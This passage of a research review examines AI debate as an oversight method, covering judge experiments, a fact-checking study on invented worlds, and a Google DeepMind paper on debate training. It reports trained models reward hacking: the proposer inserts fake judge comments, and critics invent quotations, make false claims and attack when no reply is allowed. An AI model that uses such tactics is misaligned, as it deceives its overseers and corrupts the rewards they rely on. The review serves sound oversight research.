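| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
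| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The column with the proposer's defence shows results for a form of consultancy in which the AI argues for its own solution rather than an assigned one. Debate clearly beat this consultancy in five of the eight rows: both logic rows, code with the larger Qwen models, maths with the larger Qwen models, and maths with gpt-oss.

Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference in those code and logic experiments. The judge gave the same verdict with one critique as with the full debate on 94% to 99% of problems, and for the Claude models a single critique cost about half as much. If one critique is enough for the judge, debaters have less reason to keep adding arguments.

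Adding the proposer's defence alone made the Claude judge more willing to approve solutions, right or wrong. When the judge saw only the solution, 16% of its verdicts approved a wrong solution and 21% rejected a right one. After it read the defence of the same solutions, those figures were 28% and 3%. In maths, all three judges scored lower with the defence than without it, and for gpt-oss a full debate only brought the score back to where it had been with the solution alone.

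Adding a second AI that solved the problem separately and defended its own solution did not help either. It gave the judge more to read but no independent check on the first AI. On the code problems, the larger Qwen judge's score rose by 0.02, which could be chance, and the smaller one's fell by 0.06.

In the comments on the post, one researcher objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because consultancy makes judges approve too often. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, on which debate was still ahead by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in the five rows where it had helped. The same researcher also objected that this was not really adversarial debate, since the critic was free to agree. The second objection matters more for oversight, because a critic that wins only by persuading the judge of a flaw may invent one, and the proposer would have no chance to answer after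 a single critique.

### Checking a claim or taking it on trust

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in the code and logic experiments when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. With gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen models, the critic was no better than the judge alone, and debate did not help.

Debate's benefit also depended on the judge. Its lead over consultancy on the code problems shrank from 14 points to 3 when the 122-billion-parameter model replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The debate score barely changed, but the stronger judge made much better use of the solution and its defence in consultancies. Simplifying the smaller judge's instructions also cut the lead, to 7 points, so part of the original gap came from instructions that had made that judge do badly in consultancies.

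A judge can check a critic's claim, for example by working through the program with the input that the critic says will break it. Or it can take the claim on trust, as a jury might accept an expert's opinion, and weigh it against what the proposer says. The critic's reliability matters only if the judge takes the claim on trust.

In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree of connected points whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and approved the solution. The critic then pointed out that a tree with three points must have a total of at least five, but the program accepted smaller totals. The judge made up its own test with three points, saw the program build a tree with the wrong total, and rejected the solution.

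A gpt-oss judge failed on an easier case. The critic correctly said that a program would give the wrong answer when the input was zero. The program printed 4, and the right answer was 1. Trying zero would have shown that the critic was right, but the judge instead wrote a table that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

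A language model reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking. The three stronger judges checked 78% to 100% of the time in every format. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies and 67% of cases where it saw only the solution, but in only 31% of full debates and 16% of cases with one critique. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one. Having a critic seems to have led these two judges to check less. No person checked the reviewing model's labels, though, and five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

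Even the judges that checked their work followed the critic closely. The larger Qwen judge's recall on the code problems, a measure of how many solutions it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the problems themselves, since the ones the critic got wrong were probably harder. But Elasky and colleagues concluded in the follow-up that the judges were probably rubber-stamping the critic much of the time, despite instructions to check. This weakens their earlier account of why debate worked, because a judge can appear to check a solution and still adopt the critic's verdict.

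### When a few fact checks hurt

A judge who cannot check claims alone might do better with a reliable source to consult. In a small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, one researcher invented three fictional worlds and wrote a page of history and politics about each, with a language model's help. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B then debated questions such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy. One copy defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and each made three statements.

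The judge could not read the page about the world, but it could pick statements from the debate and have another model, which had the page, check whether the text supported them. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "not addressed". The researcher compared a judge the same size as the debaters with a much smaller one, over 318 debates on 106 questions.

| Checks allowed | Wins for the wrong side, larger judge | Wins for the wrong side, smaller judge |
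|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates) | 0.0% | Not tested |

With two checks, the larger judge's wrong verdicts rose from about 6 to about 30, too large an increase to attribute to chance. The smaller judge's results are less certain, and its increase with a single check could easily be chance. The perfect score with 20 checks means little, because a judge that was wrong 1.9% of the time would get 39 debates in a row right almost half the time.

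The researcher read the debates that judges had got right without fact checks but wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true statement from the honest side, and the fact checker had answered "no". One question was whether a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid and did not mention a dispute, so the fact checker should have answered "not addressed". Better instructions might fix much of this fault in the fact checker. A search for exact words, as in the hidden-story debates, could not make this mistake.

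In about 80% of the smaller judge's errors, it chose to check a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest side, then ruled for that side when the statement proved true. This error has more to do with the number of claims, because a debater can make many such statements at no risk.

Confirming one of a debater's statements should raise a judge's confidence in that debater only slightly. Suppose that 95% of an honest debater's statements would pass a check and 80% of a dishonest debater's would, because most of the dishonest case is harmless facts. A confirmed statement is then only about 1.2 times as likely to come from the honest debater as from the dishonest one. A judge who began at even odds should become 54% confident in the debater whose statement was confirmed, which is far from enough to outweigh a good argument against that side.

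The experiment used one family of fairly old models and model-written questions, and nobody has repeated it. It also did not vary how many claims each side made. The result is a good reason to test fact checking before relying on it, but it is not evidence that fact checking usually does harm. An obvious improvement would be to make the judge say, before each check, how a "yes" or a "no" would change the verdict, and skip the check if neither would.

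### Training debaters against a model judge

None of the debaters in the experiments above had been trained against their judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics using rewards from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress.

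In the comparison runs, a single AI called Alice wrote a solution and the judge graded it. Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the rewards kept rising. Alice had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten solutions contained them. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate runs, Bob, a copy of the same model, criticised each solution. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes that the solution was correct, and Bob's was the rest. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak is more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

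In these debate runs, Bob's critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and going over it reduced the reward. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and Bob soon won on almost every problem. The team attributes this to the judge's preference for longer text. This is the clearest case in AI debate of a word limit stopping a tactic that training produced. But the team published no figures from the unlimited runs and did not report how many separate objections the long critiques contained. Bob may have won with more objections, longer explanations of one objection, or just more words.

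Runs with the three limits had similar peak accuracy, so the exact word limit seems not to have mattered much within that range. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated. The team also disliked that a critic limited to 150 words may not have room to explain a subtle error. Alice's solutions had no word limit.

Bob did not become honest even with limits. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favored the opposite, and late in training Bob rarely conceded. It learned to point out real gaps in Alice's reasoning and to quibble about wording. When the team weakened the judge by allowing it no private reasoning and fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question.

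A rebuttal from Alice helped against that kind of bluffing when the judge was weakened. Both the verdicts and the solutions stayed more accurate than in debates that ended with the critique. With the ordinary judge, the rebuttal added nothing, as Elasky and colleagues had found. One critique may be enough when the judge can check it or the critic has no reason to lie, but a weak judge facing a critic trained to win needs the rebuttal too.

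*Debate Training* contrasts its results with another 2026 experiment, in which critics learned to exploit the judge more severely. That team trained Qwen3-30B models on easier maths problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposed solutions became more accurate during training, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution as incomplete or below the standard of a proof. In the longer debates, it agreed that the solution was correct and then attacked it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

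The researchers did not report longer critiques or more claims among these tactics. Each turn was capped at 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words. This left less room for critiques to grow, but the critic could still win with empty accusations. The researchers blamed these wins on the game's rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejection and gave it the last word. The published results came from one training run per set of rules, so the details might differ in another run.

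### What might carry over to people

A person is unlikely to mistake Alice's comments for the judge's own, and people like bullet points less than models do, which suggests that some formatting tricks would fail on them too. People are more likely to share the tendency to accept a critic's word. They also rely on others when checking is slow, as most judges in the hidden-story debates did with quotations that software had checked for them. To measure this, experimenters could give one group solutions with critiques that are right half the time, without telling them the proportion, and give another group the same solutions without critiques. They would record the first group's verdicts and whether they tried the critic's example. If people with a critic check less and follow wrong critiques, they share the weaker models' problem.

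The finding that one critique is enough needs to be tested with critics who are trying to win. People could judge a solution alone, with one critique, or with a critique and a reply. Some critics would be trained to persuade, and others would be asked only for their honest opinion. If accuracy is close to 50%, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes about 390 people in each group. If the reply improves accuracy only when critics are trained to persuade, the Google DeepMind result with the weakened judge would apply to people too.

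Fact checks would be easy to test on the same invented worlds, with a person answering "yes", "no" or "not addressed" to ensure accuracy. Some judges would choose which claims to check, and others would receive checks on random claims. Adding true but irrelevant statements to one side's case would show whether human judges also mistake a confirmed fact for a good argument.

The critiques that training produced would be the most informative material for testing the effect of length. Experimenters could take critiques of correct solutions from early and late in a training run without a length limit and show them to people who had not seen the solutions before. If people reject more correct solutions after reading the late critiques, the tactic works on them too. Experimenters could then cut the late critiques to 150 words, shortening the wording of the objections for one group and removing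 some of the objections for another. Comparing the groups would show whether people had responded to the number of words or the number of claims.
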